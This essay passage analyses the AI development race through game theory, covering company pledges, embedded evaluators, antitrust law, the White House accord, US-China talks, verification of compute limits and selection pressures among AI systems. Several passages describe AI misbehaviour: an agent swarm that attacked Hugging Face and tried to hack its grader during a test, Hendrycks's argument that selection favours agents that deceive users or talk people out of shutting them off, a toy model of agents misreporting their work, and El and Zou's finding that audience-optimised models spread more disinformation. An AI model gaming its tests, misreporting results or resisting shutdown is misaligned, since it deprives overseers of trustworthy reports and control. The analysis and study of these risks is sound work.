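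Han, Santos and colleagues report in *A regulation dilemma in Artificial Intelligence development* that companies which ignore precautions always win short races in their model. In long races, if others watch for unsafe behaviour, these companies win only when the risk is low.

### When the sides disagree about the danger

Most of these models give both sides the same estimate of the danger, but experts disagree widely. Roussel and colleagues cite surveys of more than 2,700 AI researchers, in which 38% to 51% saw at least a 10% chance of a catastrophe such as a permanent loss of human control. With the payoffs in the simple model, roughly half the field would be on each side of the switch.

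Suppose one government puts the danger at 5% and the other puts it at 20%. The optimist is in a prisoner's dilemma, and expects to gain 5 by building if the other pauses. The pessimist is in a stag hunt, and would pause if it were at least 44% sure that the optimist would pause too. But if the pessimist knows the optimist's estimate, it knows that the optimist will build, so it builds too. Both race, although the pessimist expects to lose 18 and would have preferred that both pause.

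Promises from the pessimist can't help, because the optimist would take advantage of them. A penalty might help: if it lowered the optimist's payoff from building by 6, the optimist would also be in a stag hunt, though it would need to be 78% sure that the pessimist would pause before pausing itself. Evidence that raised the optimist's estimate of the risk above 10% would have a similar effect without punishing anyone.

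Two pessimistic governments can also fail to pause. Suppose both put the danger at 20%, but each thinks there is a 60% chance that the other is an optimist who will build. Each can then be at most 40% sure that the other will pause, so both build. RAND therefore stresses common knowledge of the risks, meaning that each side knows the danger, knows that the other knows it, and so on.

Just announcing an estimate may not achieve this. Even a government that intends to build would rather have its rival pause (−10 is better than −18), so it has a reason to exaggerate the danger. Aumann's objection to cheap talk applies here too. Test results that the other side can reproduce are harder to dismiss.

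Roussel and colleagues believe that governments are taking the danger more seriously. They cite open letters, opinion polls, and the safety institutes that several governments set up from 2023 onwards. These are signs of concern, but they don't show how any government weighs a catastrophe against losing to a rival.

### Leadership as the prize

Some governments want to be ahead for its own sake, or at least describe their aims that way. The United States and China could both become much richer through AI, but they can't both dominate it. An American executive order of January 2025 made it policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance", and the White House called its AI plan of July 2025 *Winning the Race*. China's national AI plan of 2017 set a goal of making the country the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030.

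Export controls also fit this reading. Slowing a rival down helps a country that wants to lead as much as speeding up does, but it does little for a country that wants only the benefits of AI. A country that feared a military defeat would restrict exports too, though, so we can't tell from the controls which motive is stronger. RAND also mentions evidence that China may care more about using AI widely than about building the most advanced models. If so, the two countries are partly competing for different things.

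If rank matters in itself, a pause that freezes it is worth more to the leader than to its rival. If being ahead during a pause is worth 5 in the simple model and being behind is worth −5, the leader prefers a joint pause to building alone once the danger passes 5%, but the laggard doesn't until it passes 15%. At 10%, only the leader is ready to stop. Japan's naval officers objected to the Washington treaty for a similar reason.

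Fudenberg and Koh's model gives a more hopeful result for companies. The closer *β* is to *α*, the more one company's gain is the other's loss, and the less they gain by advancing together. If *β* rises from 1 to 1.9 in the earlier example, the lower boundary falls from 0.5 to 0.05. Restraint can then be an equilibrium even when the danger is slight, because the companies give up almost nothing by slowing down together. But the upper boundary stays at 1, so racing is still an equilibrium wherever it was before. Companies competing mainly for rank have much to gain from an agreement to slow down, but they are unlikely to do so without one.

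### Companies, investors and late entrants

Two-player models don't cover everyone who might build advanced AI. If one builder can spoil a pause, each side has to trust all the others. In the simple model at 20%, a side that needs to be 44% sure that a single rival will pause would need to be about 85% sure of each of five rivals, if their choices were independent. At 12%, it would need to be 96% sure of each.

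More actors also make it more likely that somebody will underestimate the danger. If ten developers each have a 10% chance of wrongly placing it below the switch, there is a 65% chance that at least one will. Philosophers call this the unilateralist's curse. Extra teams can also increase the danger in Armstrong and colleagues' model. In Han and colleagues' model, the range in which carefulness spreads unaided disappears as the number of participants grows, and Roussel and colleagues expect the same in theirs.

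A government and its companies can be playing different games, although RAND assumes that countries guide what their companies do. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, a company loses only its future profits in a disaster. A government that cares about its citizens' lives has more to lose, so it may be in a stag hunt with another government while its own companies are in a prisoner's dilemma. It would then need assurance that the other government will cooperate, and penalties for its own companies if they don't. Roussel and colleagues add that governments have goals of their own, such as winning the next election, which can outweigh the country's long-term interests.

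Investors may be even more reckless. Suppose a fund has put $1 billion into an AI company and will have $10 billion if the company wins. Counting only money, the fund could gain nine times what it could lose, so racing is worthwhile until the chance of losing its stake reaches 90%. Its managers would die in the worst catastrophes like everyone else, but they may not consider it their job to weigh that risk. A company head who wants to slow down therefore has to persuade investors who don't share his reasons, or find investors who do.

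Late entrants weaken the case for treating the race as a contest between two leaders. If the leaders move at half speed, a company two years behind can catch up in four years by working at full speed. In Fudenberg and Koh's model this is part of the plan, because the follower also slows down once it draws level. But a newcomer that estimates the danger at 5% would have no reason to slow down, and the leaders would have given up their advantage to it over those four years.

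## What pledges, audits and treaties can fix in AI development

Fear of losing a lead to less careful competitors shaped much of what AI companies promised in 2026. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, had said since 2023 that it would pause development if its safeguards weren't adequate for the next model. In February 2026 it dropped that commitment. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported at the time that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

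Under the old policy, Anthropic would have paused even if everyone else kept going. Under the new one, it would pause only when it would lose little by doing so. In a stag hunt, the old promise was also useful to other companies, because a rival willing to pause if Anthropic did could count on it. A rival close behind now knows that Anthropic intends to continue, so it has a reason to continue too.

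### What one company can do alone

In November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced two smaller steps, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. Anthropic will wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model (one more capable than any before it) to improve later ones. The wait is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems speed up the development of their successors. Amodei recommended a wait of 60 to 90 days for the whole industry. Anthropic also put off the main training of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January.

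The mathematician Olle Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, finds a 14-day wait hopelessly inadequate. He considers a scenario in which dangerous capabilities are six generations of Claude away. Waits of 14 days per generation would then add up to 84 days, and waits of 60 to 90 days would add up to between 12 and 18 months. The true delay would be shorter in both cases, because researchers could keep using older models in the meantime. A company willing to accept a short delay alone, and a longer one only if its rivals do the same, might well choose numbers like these.

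Outsiders can't easily check either step. The Tech Trenches blog post *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original training schedule, and that Anthropic itself decides what counts as safety research, which the 14-day rule exempts. The post still accepts that there was some delay, because Anthropic also mentioned one in the prospectus it filed before selling shares to the public, where a false statement carries legal risk. The threat of a penalty made the claim more believable, though the law protects investors.

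Some of the benefit of the delay doesn't depend on what rivals do. Amodei said it freed staff to find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in Anthropic's systems. If those fixes make a dangerous model harder to steal, they were worth making even if no other company slowed down, much as the United States gained by giving up CFCs on its own.

*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei 2026) also describes how one company can change its rivals' incentives. When recruits choose Anthropic because of some responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. Almost without fail, he says, those companies become more interested in the practice after a few candidates have done so. This is his account of his own company, but the mechanism is plausible for practices that hold a company back less than the extra recruits help it. It probably wouldn't work for a long pause,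 since many of the people these companies compete for want to build the next model.

### Pledges that depend on rivals

According to Tech Trenches, Anthropic had earlier promised to slow down only if every rival did the same. Tech Trenches predicted that at least one rival never would, so Anthropic would never have to slow down. A promise with this condition is an assurance contract that a single holdout can block. If each of five companies independently has a 90% chance of agreeing, the chance that all five agree is 59%. If the pledge takes effect once four have agreed, the chance rises to 92%, but one company may then be free to race.

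The next attempt took its name from *Pacing the Frontier*, an open letter of July 2026. A public letter lets people see who else wants a slower race, which can help in a stag hunt, but signing one doesn't stop anybody from racing. In September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) linked to the letter and gave two reasons for slowing down. AI had begun to speed up AI development, and in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents that were supposed to be taking a test had attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, and tried to hack the system that graded them. Amodei feared that within 6 to 12 months a similar swarm could take over much of the internet.

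He proposed three steps. First, companies would let outside evaluators work inside them with roughly the same access as employees, which Anthropic committed to doing whether or not other companies did the same. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits on the rate of progress, with help from their governments. Third, democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as they could verify compliance.

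Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan* reports that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to adopt embedded evaluators too. Elon Musk, who also runs an AI company, endorsed the essay but thought research was unlikely to slow down, although companies could withhold new capabilities. Withholding them would protect the public from some misuse but do little to slow the race, because a company can use an unreleased model to build the next one.

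### What the evaluators may see

Embedded evaluators can provide assurance but not penalties. How much assurance they give depends on what they can see and publish.

Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes the access Anthropic gives METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and about the same access as Anthropic's own risk teams, except to customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture. Anthropic can't veto their findings but can require narrow redactions. METR may question these publicly as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted material. Evaluators in Anthropic's lowest tier of access, however, need its approval to publish.

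OpenAI signed agreements with the evaluators METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire on 16 November. Apollo is sending a team of six for four months. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential information from its reports, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish anything based on conversations with employees unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it some other way. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Zvi welcomes the choice of evaluators but argues that these terms don't meet Altman's promise of employee-level access. He adds that OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling a later accord with the White House, without mentioning Altman's promise.

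OpenAI matched Anthropic's practice, but apparently on weaker terms. Access is much harder to compare than a waiting period measured in days, so it is easier for a company to match a rival in name only. The companies also choose their own evaluators, and an evaluator that wants to be chosen again may hesitate to embarrass the company.

Even an honest evaluator's findings may not reassure anyone. In November, METR reported that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with the help of AI. A rival that reads this learns that Anthropic is accelerating, which in a stag hunt is a reason to accelerate as well. To support a slowdown, evaluators would need to check compliance with a specific limit at every leading company.

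### When competition law punishes cooperation

Companies that try to agree on such a limit may break the law. The American Sherman Act forbids agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Courts condemn some kinds, such as price fixing and simple agreements to restrict output, without considering whether they had good effects. They judge others by weighing the benefits against the harm to competition. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* warns that a court could treat an agreement to slow AI development as a restriction of output. If it did, even a compelling safety reason would be unlikely to save the agreement. A court would take a very different view of an agreement to fund safety research jointly while each company sets its own timetable.

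The first lawsuit over an alleged pact to slow AI came within about a week of Amodei's September essay. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that four consumers accuse Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Musk's AI company of making such an agreement. Their complaint draws on the companies' public statements, including Amodei's remark that coordination on pace would need an antitrust waiver and Altman's that OpenAI wouldn't wait for one. These are only allegations, but they show that a public promise to slow down if others do can reassure rivals and also give plaintiffs evidence for an antitrust claim.

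Competition law can turn a stag hunt into a prisoner's dilemma by penalizing companies that cooperate. In the stag hunt table, mutual cooperation is worth 5, and a player who defects alone gets 3. If companies that cooperate expect to lose 2.5 in court, mutual cooperation is worth only 2.5 to them, and defecting alone becomes the better choice.

American officials doubt that companies need an antitrust exemption. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* quotes Andrew Ferguson, the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, as saying that regulation combined with an exemption "sure sounds like moat-digging". Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, offered to meet any laboratory with a concrete concern. His predecessor, Jonathan Kanter, said that antitrust law doesn't prohibit legitimate cooperation on safety. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*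 (Hanley and Rao, 2026), published in the Washington Monthly, goes further and calls the companies' request for an exemption a ruse.

The officials are probably right about most safety work. A 2014 policy statement already tells companies that they can usually share technical information about cyber threats, but it doesn't settle whether they may agree on the pace of development or the timing of releases. The government also withdrew its general guidelines on collaboration between competitors in December 2024. According to AI Central's *The “Safety” Cartel*, the government asked for comments on new guidelines in early 2026 but hadn't issued any by the summer. In November the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) was still asking contributors whether an agreement to slow the rollout of new capabilities needs special protection.

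Competitors' enthusiasm for a cap doesn't show that the public gains, because in a positional race a cap saves the rivals money even when it leaves everyone else worse off. Loupia (2026), in *Les géants de l’IA veulent ralentir*, cites a European precedent involving a cartel of carmakers. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW a total of €875 million for agreeing with Daimler not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust more thoroughly than the law required. That agreement slowed a technology that would have protected people. AI companies would say that their agreement protects people by slowing a dangerous technology, but a court would need a way to distinguish the two kinds of agreement.

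A legal waiting period would avoid the problem, because companies that obey the same law haven't conspired with each other. It would also bind companies that don't want to slow down.

### The White House accord

On 29 September 2026 President Trump and executives of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, Nvidia and Musk's xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI in general. Under the one-page agreement, each company should monitor its models for dangerous abilities and unintended hacking, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, hire an external auditor or evaluator to check it again, and put an independent board committee in charge. Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord* reports that nobody can enforce the agreement in court, although Trump called it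 "morally binding". The heads of Microsoft and AMD and the founder of Amazon attended the meeting but did not sign.

The accord mainly helps by assuring companies about their rivals' conduct. A company that spends heavily on monitoring may worry that its rivals don't, and regular audits could relieve that worry. However, Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord neither names a common auditor nor sets a single testing method. If one auditor tries for weeks to make a model misbehave and another reads the company's paperwork, favorable reports from the two don't provide equal assurance. The companies did agree to meet regularly to develop standards, which could reduce such differences.

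None of the four layers limits how fast anyone develops AI. A company could comply fully and still race, and one that broke the accord would lose little but its reputation. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes the accord as a light approach based on what Trump called self-policing.

The signatories have since accepted some deadlines, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026), which lists the results of their 3 December meeting with members of the administration's AI task force. By 31 December each company is to form its internal team and hire an external auditor. By 31 January 2027 the companies are to have minimum internal standards in place, and aim to have their board committees meet to review compliance. The deadlines don't add a penalty, but they make some breaches easy to see, since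 a journalist can ask the six companies in January for the names of their auditors.

### Fines and compulsory audits

Since August 2026, the European Commission has been able to fine providers of general-purpose AI models up to 3% of their worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers of the most powerful models have to assess and reduce serious risks, protect the models against theft and report serious incidents.

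For a company with a turnover of €50 billion, the largest fine is €1.5 billion. If the Commission catches and fines half of all violations, then under the penalty formula even the largest fine deters only violations worth less than €750 million to the company. That is probably enough to make companies write risk reports and carry out tests, but may not be enough to make one give up the lead in a market that investors value in the trillions. The Commission can also order a company to withdraw a model from the European market, which could cost far more.

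The chance of detection may be well below half. The London think tank Chatham House writes that regulators largely lack the computing resources to evaluate leading models, so they depend on developers' own reports or on voluntary access. It contrasts the €1 billion the EU set aside to implement its AI law with the $527 billion the largest data-center companies will invest in 2026, according to industry estimates.

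Unlike a pledge, European law applies to every company that sells models in Europe, so a careful company doesn't fall behind its competitors by complying. But the duties apply mostly to models that companies put on the market, so the law largely doesn't cover a company that keeps its best model in-house and uses it to build the next one. The duties also don't limit how fast companies develop AI.

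Illinois has taken up compulsory audits in SB 315. A compulsory audit binds the company that would have refused a voluntary one, often the one its rivals worry about most. Auditors still need something definite to check. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Zvi doubts that anyone could write rules for risk reports that would be hard to game. He says Anthropic already keeps one document to satisfy California's SB 53 and another that describes what it really intends to do.

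Amodei wants a federal law with five elements: risk assessments, testing and auditing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on self-improvement, and pacing of the frontier in general. The law would set a minimum that states could exceed, and complying with it wouldn't protect a company from negligence suits. Lawsuits add a penalty that regulators don't have to impose. But like fines, they can't take more than the offender has, and in the worst catastrophes nobody would be left to sue.

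Of these five elements, the speed limit acts most directly on the race. If every company must wait 60 days before using a new model to build the next one, none gains by waiting less, as long as the expected fine exceeds the value of a secret head start. A common waiting period also leaves the companies in roughly the same order, although those that rely most on AI for their research would lose more. But an American law doesn't bind Chinese companies, and Amodei objects to a complete pause because he believes authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first.

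### The talks between the United States and China

After Trump met Xi Jinping in Washington in September, the US and Chinese governments announced a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for reporting incidents. ChinaTechNews's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both statements, which are almost identical except that the White House version uses "super intelligence" where Beijing's uses "AI". Kelly, Mishra and Murphy point out in *Before the first AI crisis* (2026) that the summit ended without a formal AI agreement.

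In November, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that the US and Chinese governments also expected to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026), from the Russian state outlet Sputnik. A day later, EconoTimes' *U.S. and China Develop Direct Alert Channel for Superintelligence Incidents* (2026) described the channel as still in development. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, the China specialist Paul Triolo explains that for the channel to work, each government first has to make its own companies report serious incidents, and the two then have to agree on which ones to pass on.

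A hotline between the American and Chinese governments could prevent an accident from escalating into a conflict. Suppose an American company's AI agents escape during a test and shut down a Chinese hospital's computers. Without a warning, the Chinese government might take this for an attack and retaliate. A hotline provides the missing information, and it needs no penalties to work because neither side wants a fight.

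It does not address the race directly. But if the governments tell each other about their near misses, they may come closer to the common knowledge of the danger that RAND stresses.

Chatham House argues that enforceable agreements are not politically possible for now. It says the United States has no incentive to restrain its industry by treaty when it could regulate at home, and China can't accept inspectors who would see confidential model weights (the numbers a model learns in training) and training methods. Chatham House expects durable rules only after a crisis makes the harm of doing nothing obvious.

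The American half of this argument is incomplete because domestic regulation restrains American companies but not Chinese ones. A government that feared a Chinese accident would still have a reason to want a treaty. Vice President JD Vance gave a different reason for hesitating. When an interviewer asked whether the United States would consider a pause if the risks became intolerable, he said he didn't know, because China might not pause too (Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025, *Avoiding an AI Arms Race with Assurance Technologies*). That reply is equally consistent with a stag hunt and a prisoner's dilemma. China's objection is a more serious obstacle, and how serious depends on how much an inspector needs to see.

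### How inspectors could check a limit on training runs

Suppose the two countries agree that nobody may train a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations. A chip that does 4 × 10¹⁴ useful calculations per second, roughly the rate of Nvidia's H100 in training, would need about 2.9 million days to reach that limit. A forbidden run therefore takes about 29,000 such chips for 100 days, or 2,900 chips for nearly three years.

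Only a few companies can make advanced AI chips, so inspectors could start from the factories' records, give each chip an ID and track it to its owner. They would miss smuggled chips, chips from secret factories and chips that owners falsely reported as broken. If a country has three million chips and inspectors lose track of 1% of them, the missing chips are enough for a forbidden training run. A looser limit on training runs is much easier to police, as is a looser cap on spending in a contest. If the limit were ten times higher, a violator would have to hide about 10% of the country's chips.

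**Inspecting the data centers.** A cluster of 29,000 chips uses about 40 megawatts, as much as tens of thousands of homes. Satellites and electricity records can help find buildings like that, and inspectors can then compare the chips inside with the list. Several smaller sites would be harder to spot, and a data center for ordinary cloud services may look much the same from above. Inspectors also can't tell what a chip has been doing by looking at it, because computations leave no physical trace that they could measure. Ammann and Hastings-Woodhouse contrast this with uranium, which inspectors can measure to find out whether someone has enriched it beyond what a power station needs.

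Nuclear inspectors know how often to visit because they can estimate how long a country would need to make enough material for a bomb. Nobody can reliably estimate how long an AI laboratory needs to reach a dangerous capability, so it is hard to say whether quarterly visits would be enough.

Chip owners would have to declare what their chips are doing, and inspectors would need a way to test the declarations. In *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023), Yonadav Shavit proposed that chips occasionally save a snapshot of the model weights in their memory. Inspectors would examine a random sample of chips and check whether the snapshots fit the declared training run, for example by repeating a short stretch of it. The sample could be small. If a forbidden run uses 1% of the declared chips, a random sample of 300 has a 95% chance of including at least one chip from that run.

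A limit on the computing power used in training, checked by sampling declared chips, can fail in several ways. The sample will miss any chips the owner hasn't declared. An owner may also split a large run into several that each stay below the limit, or describe training as ordinary use. Disguising training this way has become easier because models now learn partly by producing huge numbers of trial answers, which looks a lot like answering customers. A fixed limit also becomes less restrictive as algorithms improve. Anson Ho and colleagues estimated in *Algorithmic progress in language models* (2024) that the computing power needed for a given level of performance had halved about every eight months. At that rate, a run at the limit after two years can achieve what would have taken eight times as much computing power at the start.

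**Building the check into the chip.** Ammann and her colleagues have proposed adding a secure processor that monitors what goes in and out of a chip and blocks forbidden computations. The chip would disable itself if anyone tampered with it, and a group of governments would have to approve any change to its rules. This could answer China's objection, because the processor would check compliance on the chip without sending anyone the weights. It would also prevent violations, which matters when a violation might do more harm than any later punishment could make up for. Ammann helped design the scheme, so she has a stake in it. The scheme wouldn't cover chips already in use that lack the processor, and both governments would have to believe that the other hadn't hidden a way around it.

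The checks reinforce each other only if they fail for different reasons. If three of them each miss 30% of violations independently, together they miss less than 3%. But every check that starts from the list of declared chips and buildings will miss an undeclared chip in an undeclared building. That is a good reason to protect whistleblowers, since a secret cluster needs engineers and some of them may report it.

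*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), a technical review by Mauricio Baker and colleagues, finds that states could eventually verify rules on large-scale AI development through six largely independent approaches: security features built into chips, two kinds of monitoring device attached to them, and three methods that rely on people, such as whistleblower programs. But engineers have yet to build or stress-test many of the devices, and the review warns that governments could abuse them. Two governments that wanted a strict limit now would have to start with cruder methods and accept more doubt about each other's compliance.

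### Distrust or temptation

If a pledge or a treaty breaks down, the parties need to know whether distrust or temptation was the cause before they choose a remedy. The conduct of the company that left offers some evidence:

| Evidence | Points to distrust | Points to temptation |
|---|---|---|
| **Inspectors confirm that rivals comply** | It keeps the pledge or returns to it | It breaks the pledge anyway |
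| **Timing** | It stops complying after signs that a rival has cheated | It stops when a large prize comes within reach |
| **Manner** | It leaves openly and offers to return | It cheats in secret |
| **Inspection of its own work** | It invites inspectors so that rivals can relax | It keeps inspectors away from more than its trade secrets |
| **Internal documents** | They predict that rivals will cheat | They calculate what it could gain while rivals comply |

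The best test of why companies break a pledge is to confirm that all of them are keeping it, which removes the fear that rivals are cheating and leaves only the temptation to cheat. No AI pledge has been tested this way so far. If evaluators at all the leading companies confirmed that each was waiting 14 days, and one company then quietly stopped waiting, distrust would be a poor explanation. If the companies instead moved towards 60 days as the reports came in, they had probably been in a stag hunt, where each prefers to cooperate if the others do.

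A company's support for a binding law doesn't show which of the two games it is playing, because players in both would prefer a rule that binds everyone to a race. Anthropic's call for a compulsory wait of 60 to 90 days is consistent with either game, and so is its decision in February to stop promising a pause that its rivals might not join.

The negotiations over evaluators are ambiguous too. Reuters reports that Anthropic and OpenAI both sought significant control over what reviewers could publish, for fear of leaking trade secrets. An honest company with valuable secrets would want that control, but so would a company with something to hide. Internal documents could settle such questions, and if the antitrust lawsuit gets far enough, the court might order the companies to hand some over.

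Neither explanation fits if every signatory kept its word but companies that never signed overtook them. Both may fit if the signatories differ, as the optimistic and pessimistic governments do in the simple model. One company might break the pledge because it is tempted to, and another because it expects the first to break it. Better inspection alone would then only confirm the second company's fears.

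## Selection among AI systems, companies and states

A pledge that nobody breaks can still fail if the companies that signed it shrink and companies that did not sign take their place. Similar selection could also occur among the AI systems that companies build and among the states that govern the companies.

| Level | What varies | How copies arise | What decides success |
|---|---|---|---|
| **AI systems** | Training, instructions, tools, limits on behaviour | Developers copy a model, build on it or imitate a rival's | Test scores, users, revenue |
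| **Companies** | Products, routines, how much they leave to AI | Growth, takeovers, imitation | Profits and investors' confidence |
| **States** | Laws, taxes, armies, how much they depend on citizens | Imitation, occasionally conquest | Wealth, military power, order at home |

People choose deliberately at all three levels, so the comparison with evolution is loose. A developer who finds that a model flatters its users can retrain it without waiting for flattering models to die out. Investors who expect profits later can keep a company going through years of losses. There are only about 200 states, and they rarely disappear. The political scientist Tanisha Fazal found in *State Death* (2007) that conquest almost never eliminated a state after 1945. Selection among states therefore works mainly through unequal growth and through governments copying whatever seems to make a neighbour strong.

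A trait that succeeds at one level can do harm at another, as pecking did among the hens. Harré (2025), in *From Firms to Computation*, adapts the Price equation to companies that use both people and AI agents. One term covers selection between companies. Others cover selection among the people in each company, selection among its AI agents, and how the success of each group varies with the performance of the other. An agent can adapt in milliseconds, while people take days or weeks and rules take months or years, so an agent may have found several more tricks by the time a company has written a rule against one.

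### Hendrycks's argument

*Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans* (Hendrycks, 2023) starts from the biologist Richard Lewontin's three conditions for natural selection: members of a population must differ, later members must resemble earlier ones, and some kinds must spread faster than others. AI systems meet all three. They differ because customers want different systems for different jobs. Later systems resemble earlier ones because developers build new versions from old ones, and even a model trained from scratch inherits methods and data that worked before. Some kinds spread faster because people copy some systems far more than others.

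The alarming part of the argument is the second premise, that selection tends to favour selfishness, since web browsers also meet the conditions for selection and few people fear them. Hendrycks imagines one company telling its AI agent never to break the law and another telling its agent not to get caught. The second agent can do everything the first can, plus a few profitable illegal things, so it earns more and other companies copy it. Agents that only appear useful, or that talk people out of switching them off, spread in the same way, whether or not they intend to. If agents come to design their successors, a generation could last minutes. At two minutes per generation, a type with a 5% advantage would grow from 1% of the population to half in about three hours.

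Hendrycks uses "selfish" broadly, for anything that spreads at somebody else's expense. An AI that takes over a person's job often counts. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (2023), which restates the argument, also counts AI systems that help people build more intelligent but less interpretable ones. A washing machine that replaces a laundry worker is selfish in this sense too, so the spread of selfish machines is unsurprising. The catastrophe requires a narrower kind of selfishness, such as deceiving people or seizing power, and showing that systems that do this have an advantage takes separate evidence.

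Yann LeCun, a pioneer of modern AI, doesn't expect AI systems to have a survival instinct, because they never went through natural selection. The philosopher Maarten Boudry quotes him in the essay *The Selfish Machine*, but asks whether the assumption is wrong. LeCun's point about how AI systems came into being doesn't address Hendrycks's worry, which is about what will happen to them later.

Boudry and Friederich offer a better reply in *The Selfish Machine?*, an academic paper with almost the same title. They compare the development of AI to the domestication of animals. The more that intelligent planners direct an evolutionary process, the less it resembles the process that produced lions. People can select AI systems for docility and obedience, so it isn't clear that selfish systems would win even in a ruthless market.

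But deliberate breeding can go wrong, as it did when egg producers selected hens only for the number of eggs they laid. When Muir changed the selection criterion, the hens became gentler within a few generations, and developers can retrain a model much faster.

In Marginal Revolution's *Does natural selection favor AIs over humans?* (2023), an economist complained that Hendrycks had reached extreme conclusions without a formal model. Even a very small model shows that whether selection favours deception depends on how often customers check agents' work and how strongly they react to false claims. Suppose an honest agent completes 80 of 100 tasks and reports 80, while a dishonest one completes 75 and reports 95. Customers who believe the reports choose the dishonest agent. If customers check a tenth of its work, they find about two of its 20 false claims. If they deduct eight points for each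 one they find, its score falls from 95 to 79, and they choose the honest agent.

Boudry acknowledges the danger in *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (Quillette, 2026), where he calls selection a proven way to produce selfish and aggressive creatures and says it works as well in computers as in living things. A summary of his argument on the website Human Progress advises against creating AI systems that evolve in uncontrolled, competitive environments. He and Hendrycks seem to disagree mainly about how much control people will keep.

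### Training models to win an audience

El and Zou tested what happens when the audience sees only the message. They had two small open models, Qwen and Llama, write sales pitches for electronics, campaign statements for congressional candidates, and social media posts about news articles. Each model wrote competing messages about the same product, candidate or article. Another model, GPT-4o-mini, played 20 people with different biographies, who commented on the messages and picked one. El and Zou then trained each writing model to write more like the winners. In a second version, the models also learned to predict the audience's comments, and the figures below come from that version. Each task used 1,024 items for training and another 1,024 for testing.

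The trained models beat their untrained selves in 50.5% to 57.5% of contests. El and Zou had told them to stay truthful, but a checking model, GPT-4o, usually found more harmful content than before:

| Share of messages with | Qwen before | Qwen after | Llama before | Llama after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Misrepresented products** | 0.9% | 1.3% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| **Election disinformation** | 5.7% | 7.2% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
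| **Populist rhetoric** | 26.7% | 29.9% | 23.0% | 25.0% |
| **Social media disinformation** | 1.7% | 4.8% | 7.8% | 5.5% |
| **Encouragement of unsafe behaviour** | 1.6% | 1.9% | 1.0% | 1.4% |

The 188.6% increase in disinformation reported in the abstract is for Qwen's social media posts, where the rate rose from under 2% to nearly 5%. Llama's posts became more accurate. The abstract also pairs a 4.9% gain in votes with a 22.3% rise in disinformation, but the gain is from Llama and the rise is from Qwen trained with the other method. Disinformation from Llama rose 26.2%, so the mismatch doesn't exaggerate the problem.

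Real people preferred the trained Llama's product descriptions in 520 of 925 comparisons, or 56%, so the skill carried over from simulated customers to real ones. Training raised Llama's win rate against the original model by 5.9 percentage points, but its share of misleading pitches by only 0.3 points. Even if every extra misleading pitch had turned a certain loss into a win, about 95% of the gain would come from honest improvements or from tricks that the checker missed. For Qwen's social media posts, the extra disinformation could account for up to two fifths of the gain. A seller could probably give up the deception without losing many sales, while someone who wants attention on social media might lose more.

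El and Zou also repeated the experiment with a simulated audience defined by age, income and similar facts instead of biographies. Misrepresentation and populism again rose, by an average of 18% and 19%. Election disinformation didn't change on average, and encouragement of unsafe behaviour fell by about 6%. El and Zou suggest training on feedback from real people next, because they know things the simulated ones don't and can punish a seller who invents facts.

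The experiment shows how a training criterion can change a model, but it doesn't show one model replacing another in a market. For that to happen, companies would have to notice that the trained model sold more and copy it, and customers would have to keep buying after receiving the goods.

### When institutions no longer need people

Companies and states could also become worse for people because the conditions for success change. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that people influence the economy, culture and the state by voting, striking and choosing what to buy, and by being needed as workers, taxpayers, soldiers and audiences. Being needed gives even a selfish ruler a reason to look after them. For example, the autocratic governments of South Korea and Taiwan invested in education, which Kulveit and colleagues think helped turn both countries into democracies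 two generations later.

If AI systems do the work, people become less necessary even if nobody sets out to disempower them. Workers now receive about 60% of American GDP. Suppose a country produces 100, pays 60 of it to workers, and taxes all income at 30%. A school programme that costs 1 and makes workers 10% more productive brings in an extra 1.8 in taxes, so a government that cares only about revenue will fund it. Now suppose AI raises output to 300, but workers earn only 6. The same programme would bring in only 0.18, so that government would no longer have a reason to fund it, even though its total tax revenue would have tripled.

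Harré describes a case where workers were protected because their employer needed them. A scheduling program at Amazon improved its efficiency scores by giving people shifts less than eight hours apart, which company policy allowed. Absences and safety incidents increased, workers protested, and the company eventually abandoned the program. In a warehouse without workers, managers would not have had absences as a warning sign.

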